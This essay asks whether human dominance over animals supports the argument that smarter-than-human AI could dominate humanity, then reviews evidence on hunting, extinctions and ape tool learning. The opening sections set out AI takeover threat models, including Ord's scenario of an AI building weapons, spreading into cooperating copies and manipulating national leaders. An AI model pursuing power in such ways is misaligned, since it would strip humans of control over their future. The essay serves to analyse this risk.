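# Human dominance over other animals as evidence about technological and social routes to power

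## The argument from human dominance, and the rival explanations of it

Human dominance over other animals is the power to determine whether members of other species live, where they live and how they breed. Humans exercise this power both deliberately, as when a farmer sends a lamb to slaughter, and unintentionally, as when a mining company fells a forest without considering the apes in it. Archaeologists, anthropologists and students of animal behaviour disagree about how humans gained this power. Some give most of the credit to clever individuals. Others credit know-how passed down from earlier generations, cooperation, or skill in handling animals.

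The question of how humans came to dominate other animals also interests people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that humans dominate other animals through greater intelligence, so AI more intelligent than humans could come to dominate humans. This human–animal argument combines a claim about the future of AI with a claim about the human past. Evidence from archaeological digs, field studies and experiments bears directly on the claim about the past.

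### How its users state the argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the argument the "gorilla problem", and the name is still used. Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence.

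In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book, Russell responds to the claim by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, that intelligence has many dimensions and "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, yet survive only because humans allow it. Humans therefore had to lead only in the mental abilities that matter for power, which Russell does not identify in his reply.

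The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the example of gorillas five years earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humankind would depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence. He traces the human lead to relatively minor changes in brain size and organisation, which let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over the generations far better than any other species.

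In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom argues that technology is the proximate cause of the present human position and the human mind is the ultimate cause. Only about 250,000 generations separate people from the last ancestor they share with Kanzi, an ape who learned to use some 200 symbols. Complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so whatever distinguishes a physicist's brain from Kanzi's cannot be very complicated. He concludes that a few small changes were enough to take humans from using broken branches to building ballistic missiles, and that a further change in whatever does the thinking could have equally large consequences. Bostrom also points out that a chimpanzee is, by his estimate, about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man. He says chimpanzees have not switched humanity off because humans anticipate threats and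 plan around them, which a superintelligent machine would do even better.

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) emphasizes that humanity can choose its future, while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot. He calls this difference a direct result of humans' "unique mental abilities". If researchers built AI that surpassed people in almost every domain, humans would no longer be the most intelligent entities on Earth. Ord thinks people might still find ways to keep control, but he reports that the few researchers working on ways to do this are finding it far harder than they expected.

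Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, says more about how intelligence turns into power. Intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, according to Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, and so control the world to a greater extent than any other species. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks.) Ngo speaks of the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He defends it in four parts:

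- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned with human ones, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want.
- The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

His claim is that all this has a significant chance of happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

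Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart compress the argument further in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Their conclusion is also the boldest: once a cognitively superior "species" appears, humans *will* lose control over the future. A weaker wording, closer to Ngo's and Ord's, would run like this:

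1. Humans dominate other animals.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent than other animals.
3. What greater intelligence did for humans against other animals, it could do for another kind of agent against humans.
4. People may build AI that is more intelligent than humans.
5. That AI may act on its own, in pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones.
6. Therefore AI could come to dominate humans, and humans would lose the power to decide their own future.

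Premise 2, that greater intelligence explains human dominance, can mean different things depending on what "intelligence" includes. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo takes it to mean the use of generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the argument "far from airtight" but agrees that something about human minds seems centrally important. He points to humans' ability to plan, learn, communicate, deduce, remember, explain, imagine, experiment and cooperate in ways that other species cannot. If intelligence includes all of these, premise 2 could be true whether humans got their power by deducing things, by learning from one another or by cooperating.

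### Three things that dominance can mean

"Dominance" is just as broad a term. Humans may displace a species by taking its land or food, or killing its members, until it disappears from a region or from the Earth. They may control individual animals by confining them, moving them, choosing their mates, and deciding when they die. Or they may decide a species' future, in that its survival depends more on human choices than on anything the animals do. Humans often have one of these powers over a species without the others.

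Farming, logging and hunting have removed chimpanzees from parts of their former range in Africa, so displacement is well under way. Humans have much less control over individual chimpanzees. People keep some in zoos and sanctuaries, but a wild chimpanzee may live its whole life without a human directing where it goes. Humans still control the species' future, because they decide whether the remaining forest stands and whether the laws against poaching are enforced.

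The pattern is almost the reverse for sheep, which humans dominate thoroughly but have not displaced. There are more than a billion domestic sheep, some of them on continents that sheep would not have reached without human help. Yet a shepherd controls each animal almost completely, including where it grazes and which ram it mates with, and breeders decide what the next generation will look like.

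Rats are an awkward case because humans have an enormous influence on their numbers but cannot decide them. People have poisoned and trapped rats for centuries, while also carrying them around the world on ships and feeding them in cities. Humans control laboratory rats as fully as they control sheep, but they have hardly any control over rats in sewers. Eradication teams have cleared rats from many islands, but nobody has a workable plan for clearing a continent, so humans cannot simply choose to eliminate the brown rat.

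The standard statements of the human–animal argument are about displacement and the future of species. AI Impacts describes human dominance in terms of land, saying that humans tend to get their way when they and other animals want the same ground. Bostrom's gorillas and Ord's blackbirds can no longer decide what happens to their species. Control of individual animals plays almost no part in these passages, though a farmer or dog trainer would think of that kind of power first. An explanation of how humans came to manage sheep might therefore be correct but have little to do with how they came to control the fate of gorillas.

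### Rival explanations of human dominance

There are two broad routes to power over others. The technological route is to change the physical world with tools, weapons, fire, buildings and machines. The social route works through relations between minds, and it has two forms. The first is social skill toward the dominated, which means persuading, deceiving, bonding with or commanding them. A shepherd whose flock comes when he calls has this skill. The second is cooperation among the dominant, which means sharing and coordinating within the group that holds power. Twenty hunters who drive a herd over a cliff must cooperate with one another, but they need no rapport with the herd.

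The simplest technological explanation of human success is that individual humans are better engineers than other animals. A person can look at a stone, a stick and a strip of hide, foresee how they would fit together, and make an axe. The psychologist Steven Pinker builds a general theory of unusual human traits on this idea. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) argues that people make their living by reasoning about how the world works, and that this way of life accounts for their complex toolkit, their wide range of habitats and diets, and their long childhoods. In Pinker's theory, language multiplies the benefit of knowledge because people can trade know-how as well as use it, and this trade favours cooperation. But somebody has to work out the knowledge before anyone can trade it, and Pinker attributes that capacity for reasoning to individual minds.

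Other researchers put more weight on what people learn from one another. Social learning is learning from watching others, from their teaching or from things they have made. Cumulative culture is know-how that people pass on and improve over generations, until no one could invent it alone.

Baking a loaf of bread involves both social learning and cumulative culture. A child who bakes for the first time learns socially, by watching a parent knead, hearing how to tell when the dough is ready, and following a recipe that a grandmother wrote down. The know-how behind the loaf is cumulative culture. Farmers turned wild grasses into wheat over many generations, and other people found out how to grind the grain, leaven the dough and build an oven, each starting from what earlier people had left them. A very clever adult alone in a meadow of wild grass would not produce a loaf in a lifetime, while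 the child can use this inherited knowledge to bake one in an afternoon. The child need not understand why the recipe works, just as bakers leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

If this is the right explanation of dominance, spears, fences and rifles have the same kind of history as the loaf. A hunter with a rifle had to be able to learn to use it, which is much easier than inventing it. Bostrom lists the accumulation of information among the abilities that set humans apart. By his figures, human productive capacity in early prehistory took on the order of a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. The same growth took two centuries by 5000 BC and takes about ninety minutes today. He attributes part of the acceleration to larger, denser populations, since more people had more ideas, and density helped ideas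 spread and allowed some people to specialise. Ngo also gives culture a large role. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he says that people underrate cultural evolution, through which intelligence is spread across many people rather than concentrated in one.

Accumulated know-how belongs partly to the technological route and partly to the social one. Much of what it produces is technology, but people can build it up only by learning from others.

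Cooperation is a separate possible explanation, because a group may have the tools and still fail to act together. Much of what humans do to animals takes numbers and organisation, such as a drive hunt, a fishing fleet, a fence across a valley or a ban on the ivory trade. On this view, the important difference between humans and chimpanzees is that humans can get large groups, including strangers, to follow one plan. A lone hunter with a good spear would be dangerous, but no more dominant than other dangerous animals.

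The remaining explanation is that people dominate animals by using social skill on the animals themselves. People tame animals, train them, win their trust and exploit their habits. Sheep tend to follow one another, so a person who can lead one sheep can often move the flock without touching the rest. This takes very little equipment, because the person uses the animals' own dispositions, much as a demagogue uses a crowd's fears. The explanation looks plausible for sheep and dogs, but less so for animals that people mostly kill or crowd out.

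### Which abilities a new kind of agent would need

Knowing how humans gained their power would help in judging which abilities another kind of agent would need to gain as much. If humans gained it mainly through individual engineering, a single AI system that reasoned about the physical world much better than any person might gain considerable power by inventing things, even if it began with little help from others. If accumulated know-how was the main source, reasoning ability would matter less, and the system would need access to what earlier generations had found out and some way to add to it.

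If cooperation explains human dominance, the number of agents and how reliably they kept to a common plan would matter, and a single brilliant system might not be a great threat. If humans dominated animals mainly through social skill, the ability to watch for would be understanding and influencing people, since an agent with that ability could gain power without inventing anything.

Ord's sketch of how an AI system might take control draws on nearly all of these abilities. In it, the system develops new weapons, spreads into millions or billions of cooperating copies, and manipulates the leaders of major powers. He argues that it would not need robots, because Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won control of large parts of the world by using words to convince millions of other people to do the fighting. But those men ruled over members of their own species, who could understand what they said,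 whereas humans gained their power over gorillas without a common language.

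## How people gained power over wild animals

People gained most of their power over wild animals by killing them and taking the land they lived on. Neither requires any understanding between people and animals. The methods differ considerably in the equipment they require and how many people have to act together.

### Ways of killing, confining and displacing animals

A person with a spear can wound an animal from beyond the reach of its teeth and hooves, which makes it possible to hunt animals much larger than the hunter. Chimpanzees, by contrast, have to catch the monkeys they hunt by hand. Archaeologists at Schöningen in Germany found wooden spears, at least 200,000 years old, among the bones of butchered horses. Making one takes a straight young tree, a stone blade and some hours of work. A stone tip causes a more severe wound, but the maker must also know how to flake the point and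 fix it to the shaft. Spear-throwers and bows came later and added range. One person can use any of these weapons, though a group is better at tracking a wounded animal and guarding the carcass.

Fire takes even less equipment. Someone with a burning branch can set light to dry grass to flush animals out of cover or to bring up fresh shoots that attract grazers later. But burning the same land year after year requires neighbours to agree on when and where to burn.

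Animal drives depend far more on coordination than on tools. At Head-Smashed-In, a cliff in Alberta, hunters ran bison over the edge for more than 5,000 years. They marked long approach lanes with piles of stones, and people posted along the lanes kept the herd from turning. Everyone had to act at the right moment, because a gap in the line could let the whole herd escape. Elephant catchers in South Asia captured animals alive the same way, using hundreds of beaters to drive a herd into a stockade. A snare, by contrast, needs only a loop of cord or wire and one person who knows which paths the animals use, and it keeps working after the trapper leaves.

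People have kept dogs for at least 14,000 years, and dogs can find, chase and hold prey that a person on foot would lose. *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna* (Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that hunters around South Africa's Kruger National Park commonly use barking dogs to drive prey towards people waiting with hand weapons or guns. These hunters need social skill to control the dogs but not to control the prey.

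Some hunters deceive their prey. Duck hunters in Nevada made decoys out of reeds about 2,000 years ago, moose hunters imitate the call of a cow moose, and at some bison drives a runner disguised as a calf drew the herd forward. These methods are better described as tricks on an animal's perception, even though deception counts as social skill toward the dominated. A duck lands beside a decoy because the decoy looks like a resting duck, and the hunter needs no bond with the bird. Lures also play a small part overall, since they only bring an animal within range of a weapon, net or trap. Tuna fishing is an exception in scale. Crews catch a large share of the world's tropical tuna by setting out floating rafts, because tuna gather under drifting objects, but they still need a ship and an enormous net.

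Farming, which began some 11,000 years ago, let people displace animals without hunting them. A farmer needs seed or livestock, cutting and digging tools, and usually neighbours to help clear and defend land. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock production occupies more than a quarter of the Earth's land surface. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* reports that numbers of 18 common wild species in Kenya's rangelands fell by an average of 68 per cent between 1977 and 2016, while sheep and goats increased by 76 per cent and cattle fell by a quarter. Livestock leave less grass for wild grazers such as gazelles, but these trends do not prove that the growth in sheep and goats caused the wildlife decline.

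One person with a rifle can kill an elephant from a hundred metres away. The hunt needs hardly any coordination, but making the rifle and its ammunition takes miners, metalworkers, chemists and traders. Industrial whaling needed cooperation in both manufacturing and hunting. Factories supplied steam-powered ships and explosive harpoons, and trained crews operated them.

Roads and land clearance resemble hunting even less. A logging road lets hunters reach the interior of a forest and send meat to distant towns. Clearing the forest takes chainsaws, bulldozers and fuel, as well as investors, buyers and a government that grants the land.

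### Biomass, kill rates and fear

The result can be measured by weight. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 38 million. That is roughly three kilograms for each person on Earth. The estimate combines population estimates for several hundred wild species with a model, built from them, for the land species that nobody has counted. Wild marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes (20 to 80 million), humans about 390 million and livestock about 630 million. Wild land mammals therefore make up less than 2 per cent of the weight of all mammals.

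In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, according to a later study by the same group, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Humans and domesticated mammals have since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. Marine mammals' total weight is down by about 70 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of their species have gone extinct, so a count of extinct species would miss most of what whalers did. The researchers acknowledge that the historical figures rest on limited data.

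Weight is only an indirect sign of power, since bacteria outweigh all animals many times over but do not control them. The figures for mammals are better evidence because we know that people caused them by breeding and feeding livestock and killing whales. The same laboratory also measured movement, multiplying the total weight of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. By this measure, humans move 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined, mostly by car and motorbike, according to Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Vehicles explain only part of this gap. There are so many people that their walking alone comes to six times the wild total.

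Kill rates measure human power over prey more directly. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compiled 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator kills in a year, and compared modern hunters and fishers with other predators of the same prey. Humans killed adult fish at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators. On land, hunters killed large carnivores at nine times the rate of other predators, but killed adult plant-eaters such as deer at about the same rate as other predators did (Raincoast Conservation Foundation, *The human super predator revealed*, 2015).

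Fisheries scientists have disputed the number for fish. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators*, a collection of responses to the study, Ray Hilborn points out that the study compares humans with other predator species one at a time. Many species eat a particular fish, and most of them take very little of it, so the median is low. He gives the example of the round sardinella, a small Atlantic fish with 15 predators in the data. The median predator takes 1 per cent of the population a year, but the top three take 71, 44 and 40 per cent. Across 223 fish stocks, Hilborn found that fishing killed about half as many adults as natural causes did, and predators caused most of those natural deaths.

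Hilborn's objection rules out reading the study as saying that humans take more fish than all other predators combined. It weakens the case for human dominance less, because that case concerns the power of one species, so comparing species one by one is reasonable. It would be fairer, though, to compare humans with the strongest rival predator than with the median one, and that rival might well take more sardinella than humans do. The carnivore figure has a different weakness. Other animals seldom kill adult wolves or bears, so even moderate hunting by humans produces a large ratio. Still, it is unusual for a species to regularly kill the top predators on land, as humans do.

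Wild animals behave as though humans were more dangerous than lions. Zanette's team placed cameras and loudspeakers at waterholes in and around Kruger, which has one of the world's largest lion populations. When an animal came within about ten metres, the speaker played people talking calmly in local languages, lions growling, dogs barking, gunshots or, as a control, birds, all at the same volume. In 4,238 trials with 19 species, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole in 40 per cent less time. Eighteen of the 19 species either ran more often or left sooner when they heard people. Elephants sometimes bunched together or attacked the speaker when they heard lions, but when they heard humans they never did either and left the water more quickly.

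The voices also frightened animals more than the dogs or gunshots did. Nobody touched the animals, but the people on the recordings were only chatting, so the fear is more naturally explained by a long history of being hunted than by power through a relation between minds. Animals without that history are much less afraid of human voices and figures. On the Galápagos Islands, Charles Darwin found the birds so tame that he could push a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun.

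### The great apes

The apes in the standard human–animal argument are a good test of it, because chimpanzees and gorillas are clever, strong and closely related to humans. All population totals are rough, because apes are hard to see and field workers mostly count the nests they build to sleep in. Estimates for wild chimpanzees range from about 170,000 to 300,000. There are a little over 300,000 western gorillas, fewer than 10,000 eastern gorillas and at least 15,000 to 20,000 bonobos. Borneo has about 100,000 orangutans and Sumatra about 14,000, along with fewer than 800 of a separate species, the Tapanuli orangutan. All these species are endangered or critically endangered.

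Hunting is a leading cause of the decline of wild animals in Africa. People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*. That is more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals in the region's forests in 2000. Most of the meat doesn't come from primates, but the spread of guns threatens them in particular because hunters can shoot them in trees, where spears and ground snares seldom reach. Apes also reproduce slowly. A female chimpanzee gives birth about once every five years, so a village can wipe out the chimpanzees in the surrounding forest by shooting only a few each year.

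Hunting can eliminate animals from a forest while leaving the trees standing. *Intact but empty forests?* compares mammal numbers at hunted and control sites in the tropics. In 408 of 3,281 cases, which the paper gives as about 14 per cent, the species had vanished from the hunted site.

Forest loss has been more important for orangutans, especially where companies have replaced lowland forest with oil palm plantations. People also shoot orangutans that come into the plantations to feed. Disease, which humans only partly control, is another major cause of ape deaths, so not every ape death is evidence of human power. Ebola killed thousands of gorillas in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo in the 1990s and 2000s, and visitors can infect apes with human respiratory viruses.

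People can also reverse a decline, as they have with mountain gorillas. Only about 250 lived in the Virunga mountains in the early 1980s, and there are now more than 1,000 across their whole range, after decades of work by rangers and vets and with income from tourism. Tourism requires social skill with the gorillas, because guides have to get a group used to people before tourists can visit, which Zanette and colleagues note can take years. But people needed no such skill to bring the gorillas close to extinction with guns, snares and farms, and the gorillas' survival now depends on whether people pay for the rangers.

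### When humans became dominant

Most of the large land animal species alive 100,000 years ago are now extinct, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and the largest marsupials. The timing of these extinctions is the best evidence for when human power began. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) mapped by country the mammals of ten kilograms or more that died out, either worldwide or on a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They found that the severity of the losses closely followed the history of hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives). A later review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, reports that losses were severe where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside hominins for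 far longer. One common explanation is that African and Asian animals had time to evolve a fear of hunters.

The species that survived also became much rarer. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, reconstructed the past numbers of 139 large species from the genomes of living animals. An animal inherits two copies of each stretch of DNA, one from each parent. The larger the population, the longer ago the two copies are likely to have had a common ancestor, and the more differences they tend to have accumulated since. Researchers can use these differences to estimate when the common ancestor of each stretch lived, and use the spread of those dates across a genome to estimate how large the breeding population was in different periods.

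On average, the populations shrank by about 3 per cent between one million and 50,000 years ago, and then by about 89 per cent in the last 50,000 years. The sharp decline began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, depending on the region. To test whether climate could explain it, Bergman's team fitted a model of temperature and rainfall to each species' history before 100,000 years ago, a period that includes several ice ages, and used it to predict later population sizes. The predictions were accurate until about 75,000 years ago and then became steadily worse, because the animals declined far more than predicted. The most accurate of 32 models left out climate and assumed that each population fell after humans arrived in its region.

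The case is weakest in the Americas, where the decline began before the earliest known arrival of humans. Bergman and colleagues suggest that cooling started the decline and humans added to it later, or that people arrived earlier than archaeologists think. Their climate models used only average temperature and rainfall over long periods, so a short, violent change would hardly show up. Although the trend is clear, the absolute numbers are very uncertain. The main estimate is about 1.1 billion large mammals before the decline, but another calculation, based on nineteenth-century bison and elephant numbers, gives 95 billion.

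Some researchers put more weight on climate in North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to estimate human and large-animal populations. If growing numbers of hunters had wiped out the animals, animal numbers should have fallen as human numbers rose. They found no such relationship, but animal numbers did change with the climate. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had used the same datasets and reached a different conclusion, linking three extinctions to hunting and five to climate.

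Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022) object in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka* that dated remains are not a reliable guide to population in the period when the extinctions took place. If they are right, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence either way. A small number of hunters could also gradually exterminate an animal that breeds as slowly as a mammoth, so hunting could have caused extinctions without any surge in the human population. Climate may well have finished off some North American species, but it is a poor explanation for the losses worldwide. Large mammals had survived earlier ice ages, and Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016) rule out climate as the cause in Australia in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*.

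These dates are relevant to an objection to the human–animal argument by David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher. In *Better without AI*, he argues that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees", and that technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He credits cultural evolution for the change, on the grounds that innate intelligence had not increased.

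Chapman is partly right about the first claim. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so about 250,000 years passed before large animal populations collapsed worldwide. Yet even early humans had more power over other animals than chimpanzees, which mostly hunt prey smaller than themselves. People were killing horses with spears at Schöningen well over 100,000 years before that collapse, and Bergman's team found earlier, mild declines in Africa and Eurasia that earlier hominins may have caused. In the second claim, "a few thousand years" is much too recent. Hunters were killing mammoths about 45,000 years ago in northern Siberia, where nobody could have survived a winter without weapons, fire, warm clothing and shelter.

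The answer also depends on the kind of dominance. Humans were displacing large animals tens of thousands of years ago, but they gained close control over the lives and breeding of whole herds only with farming. The power to decide whether chimpanzees survive as a species, which no band of hunters had 45,000 years ago, came with guns, roads and large-scale forest clearance, mostly in the last two centuries.

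Chapman's main point still holds with the corrected dates. Human brains are no larger today than they were 45,000 years ago, but human power over animals has grown enormously since then. Greater innate intelligence cannot explain that growth, though it may explain why humans could begin to accumulate technology when chimpanzees did not.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether intelligence is as valuable to a species as human dominance suggests. He accepts that humans have had more immediate ecological impact than any other species, but distinguishes this from survival over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Small bodies and broad diets helped animals survive earlier mass extinctions, but there is no sign that intelligence helped. Humans may also be the only species to have invented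 ways of destroying itself.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because one side is a single species and the other is a whole lineage, and the human lineage is just as old if traced back through earlier mammals and fish. Klotz is right that 300,000 years is too short to show that human intelligence helps a species to last. But the human–animal argument is about power over others, which a species can have without lasting long. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, yet they cannot stop drug companies from catching hundreds of thousands of them a year and draining some of their blood to test medicines for contamination.

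## Tool use that does not improve over generations

Many animals make and use tools, and some have done so for thousands of years without gaining much power over other species. Chimpanzees in parts of West Africa crack nuts by placing them on a stone or tree root and hitting them with another stone or a wooden club. They have to break the shell without crushing the kernel, which young chimpanzees usually take several years to learn. Both chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys have cracked nuts for thousands of years, according to *Tool skill impacts the archaeological evidence across technological primates*. The oldest known chimpanzee hammers, from the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, are about 4,300 years old and resemble those that chimpanzees use there now.

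The University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* describes how chimpanzees in the Congo region fish for termites with two tools. The chimpanzee first drives a strong stick through hard soil to open a tunnel to an underground nest. It then pulls a long plant stem through its teeth until the end frays into a brush, presses the brush into a point and threads it down the tunnel. The termites bite the stem to defend the nest, and the chimpanzee pulls the stem out and nibbles them off.

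New Caledonian crows tear strips from the stiff leaves of pandanus trees and use them to fish grubs out of logs. They make a wide version, a narrow version and a stepped version that tapers towards the tip. According to *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), all three seem to have developed from a single design. If so, crows have modified a tool over generations, but only a few times.

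Most of these tools help an animal reach food that is hidden or has a hard shell. The nearest thing to a weapon is the sharpened stick that chimpanzees at Fongoli in Senegal jab into tree hollows to get at bushbabies, primates small enough to hold in one hand. Nobody has seen chimpanzees develop the stick into a spear that could kill an antelope.

### The latent-solution hypothesis

The psychologists Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello proposed an explanation in *Ratcheting up the ratchet* (2009). They argued that ape traditions consist of latent solutions, behaviours that an individual of the species can invent without seeing anyone else do them. A young chimpanzee living among chimpanzees that crack nuts finds nuts and stones lying together and sees that the shells contain food. But it works out the movements for itself instead of copying them.

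This would explain why ape tools stay the same. If every chimpanzee has to reinvent nut-cracking, the technique can never become more complicated than one chimpanzee can work out in a lifetime. An unusually clever animal might find a better method, but the method would be lost when it died unless others could invent it too.

Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* that ape cultures consist largely or solely of behaviours that individual apes can develop without copying the technique from others. They acknowledge that most researchers think apes copy at least some techniques from one another.

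To test whether a behaviour is a latent solution, researchers give the necessary materials to animals that have never seen the behaviour. If even one animal performs it, the species can evidently invent it. Captive chimpanzees with no relevant experience have cracked nuts and used sticks to scoop algae out of water, and captive gorillas have worked out how to eat stinging nettles.

An animal's failure to use a tool is harder to interpret than a success, because the animal might have succeeded with more time or more interest in the reward. For example, one subspecies of long-tailed macaque in Southeast Asia often opens shells with stones. A closely related subspecies lives alongside it and even interbreeds with it, but has never been seen using tools in the wild. Yet *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes a captive macaque of the second subspecies that spontaneously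 used a stick to rake in apples that had fallen outside its enclosure.

### Skills that animals learn but do not invent

The chimpanzees of Bossou in Guinea crack nuts, but those at Seringbara, a few kilometres away in the Nimba Mountains, do not. Koops and colleagues tested whether the Seringbara chimpanzees would invent the skill if they had the materials (*Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*, 2022). In four experiments, the team left out palm nuts with stones, a whole bunch of palm fruit, palm nuts already cracked by people, and Coula nuts with stones. Each experiment ran for several months, and between 16 and 53 chimpanzees visited each site, according to the AFP report *Copy or innovate?* (2022). Parties of chimpanzees visited 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but they never cracked a nut.

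Koops's team concluded that nut-cracking is probably a product of social learning. Critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, since many showed little interest even in the open ones. The experiment also did not show that the Seringbara chimpanzees could learn nut-cracking by watching others.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, addressed both problems with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They built a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole, and let the drawer slide back. The box then released a few peanuts.

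The box stood in each group's enclosure for three months, with about 75 balls lying around it. The chimpanzees clearly wanted the peanuts, and each group once broke off the lid to get them, but none operated the drawer. The researchers left the boxes in place for another eight months, checking them only occasionally, and never found a ball inside.

They then trained one female from each group, out of sight of the others, in eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. When these two females used the box in front of their groups, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to use it within two months. All 14 had watched from close by at least nine times before their first success. But another chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 successful attempts and never managed one herself.

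The order in which the chimpanzees learned also depended on how often they had watched others succeed. The researchers estimated that social transmission accounted for between 18.5 and 100 per cent of the learning. That range is very wide, but it rules out all 14 having worked out the box alone.

Defenders of the latent-solution hypothesis can still reply that a chimpanzee watching the trained female may only have noticed that the ball and the drawer belonged together, then worked out the rest without copying her sequence of actions. Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiment whether the chimpanzees learned this way or by copying. So apes may still be poor at copying know-how in the strict sense. But if they can use any kind of social learning to acquire skills that dozens of them failed to invent in months, their traditions are not limited to what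 each animal can invent alone.

Bridges and colleagues obtained a similar result with bumblebees. They put sugar solution under a lid that a bee could turn by pushing a red tab, but the bee first had to push aside a blue tab that blocked the red one, and it got no reward for that step. In three colonies without a demonstrator, no bee opened a box, although the colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24.

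The researchers had trouble even training the demonstrators. Bees readily learned to push the red tab but would not touch the blue one until the team put a temporary reward beneath it, and the training took about two days. The researchers then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, after at most 13 hours with a demonstrator. The colonies without a demonstrator had spent 36 or 72 hours with the boxes.

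The sample is small, and the demonstrator's technique may have mattered. All five successful bees had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned the task. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that only humans can learn behaviors they could not have invented on their own.

Bumblebees have little opportunity to use this ability. A colony of the species in the experiment normally lives for less than a year, and only the young queens survive the winter, so workers cannot pass a skill on to the next year's workers. In both experiments, people designed the boxes and coaxed the first animals through steps that those animals would probably not have found alone. The results show that a difficult skill can spread among chimpanzees or bees once one animal has it, but not that either species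 would invent such skills and add to them.

Female chimpanzees usually leave the group they were born in when they reach adulthood, and they can take techniques with them. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) used genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities to compare past migration between groups with the behaviours those groups share. Long stretches of shared DNA break up over the generations, so their length helps show how recently two groups had common ancestors. The researchers used this method to trace links back about 5,000 years, and used genetic variants that were rare outside particular groups to trace links back about 15,000 years.

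The team then mapped 15 foraging behaviours and sorted them by whether they required no tool, one tool or a set of tools. Groups linked by past migration were more likely to share toolsets, such as the two-tool method of termite fishing, but were no more likely to share the simplest behaviours. We would expect this if chimpanzees can easily reinvent a simple behaviour but usually have to learn a toolset from someone who already has it. Where one group used a complete toolset and another used only some of its parts, the genetic markers also indicated past migration between them, which suggests that chimpanzees built the toolsets by adding to simpler techniques.

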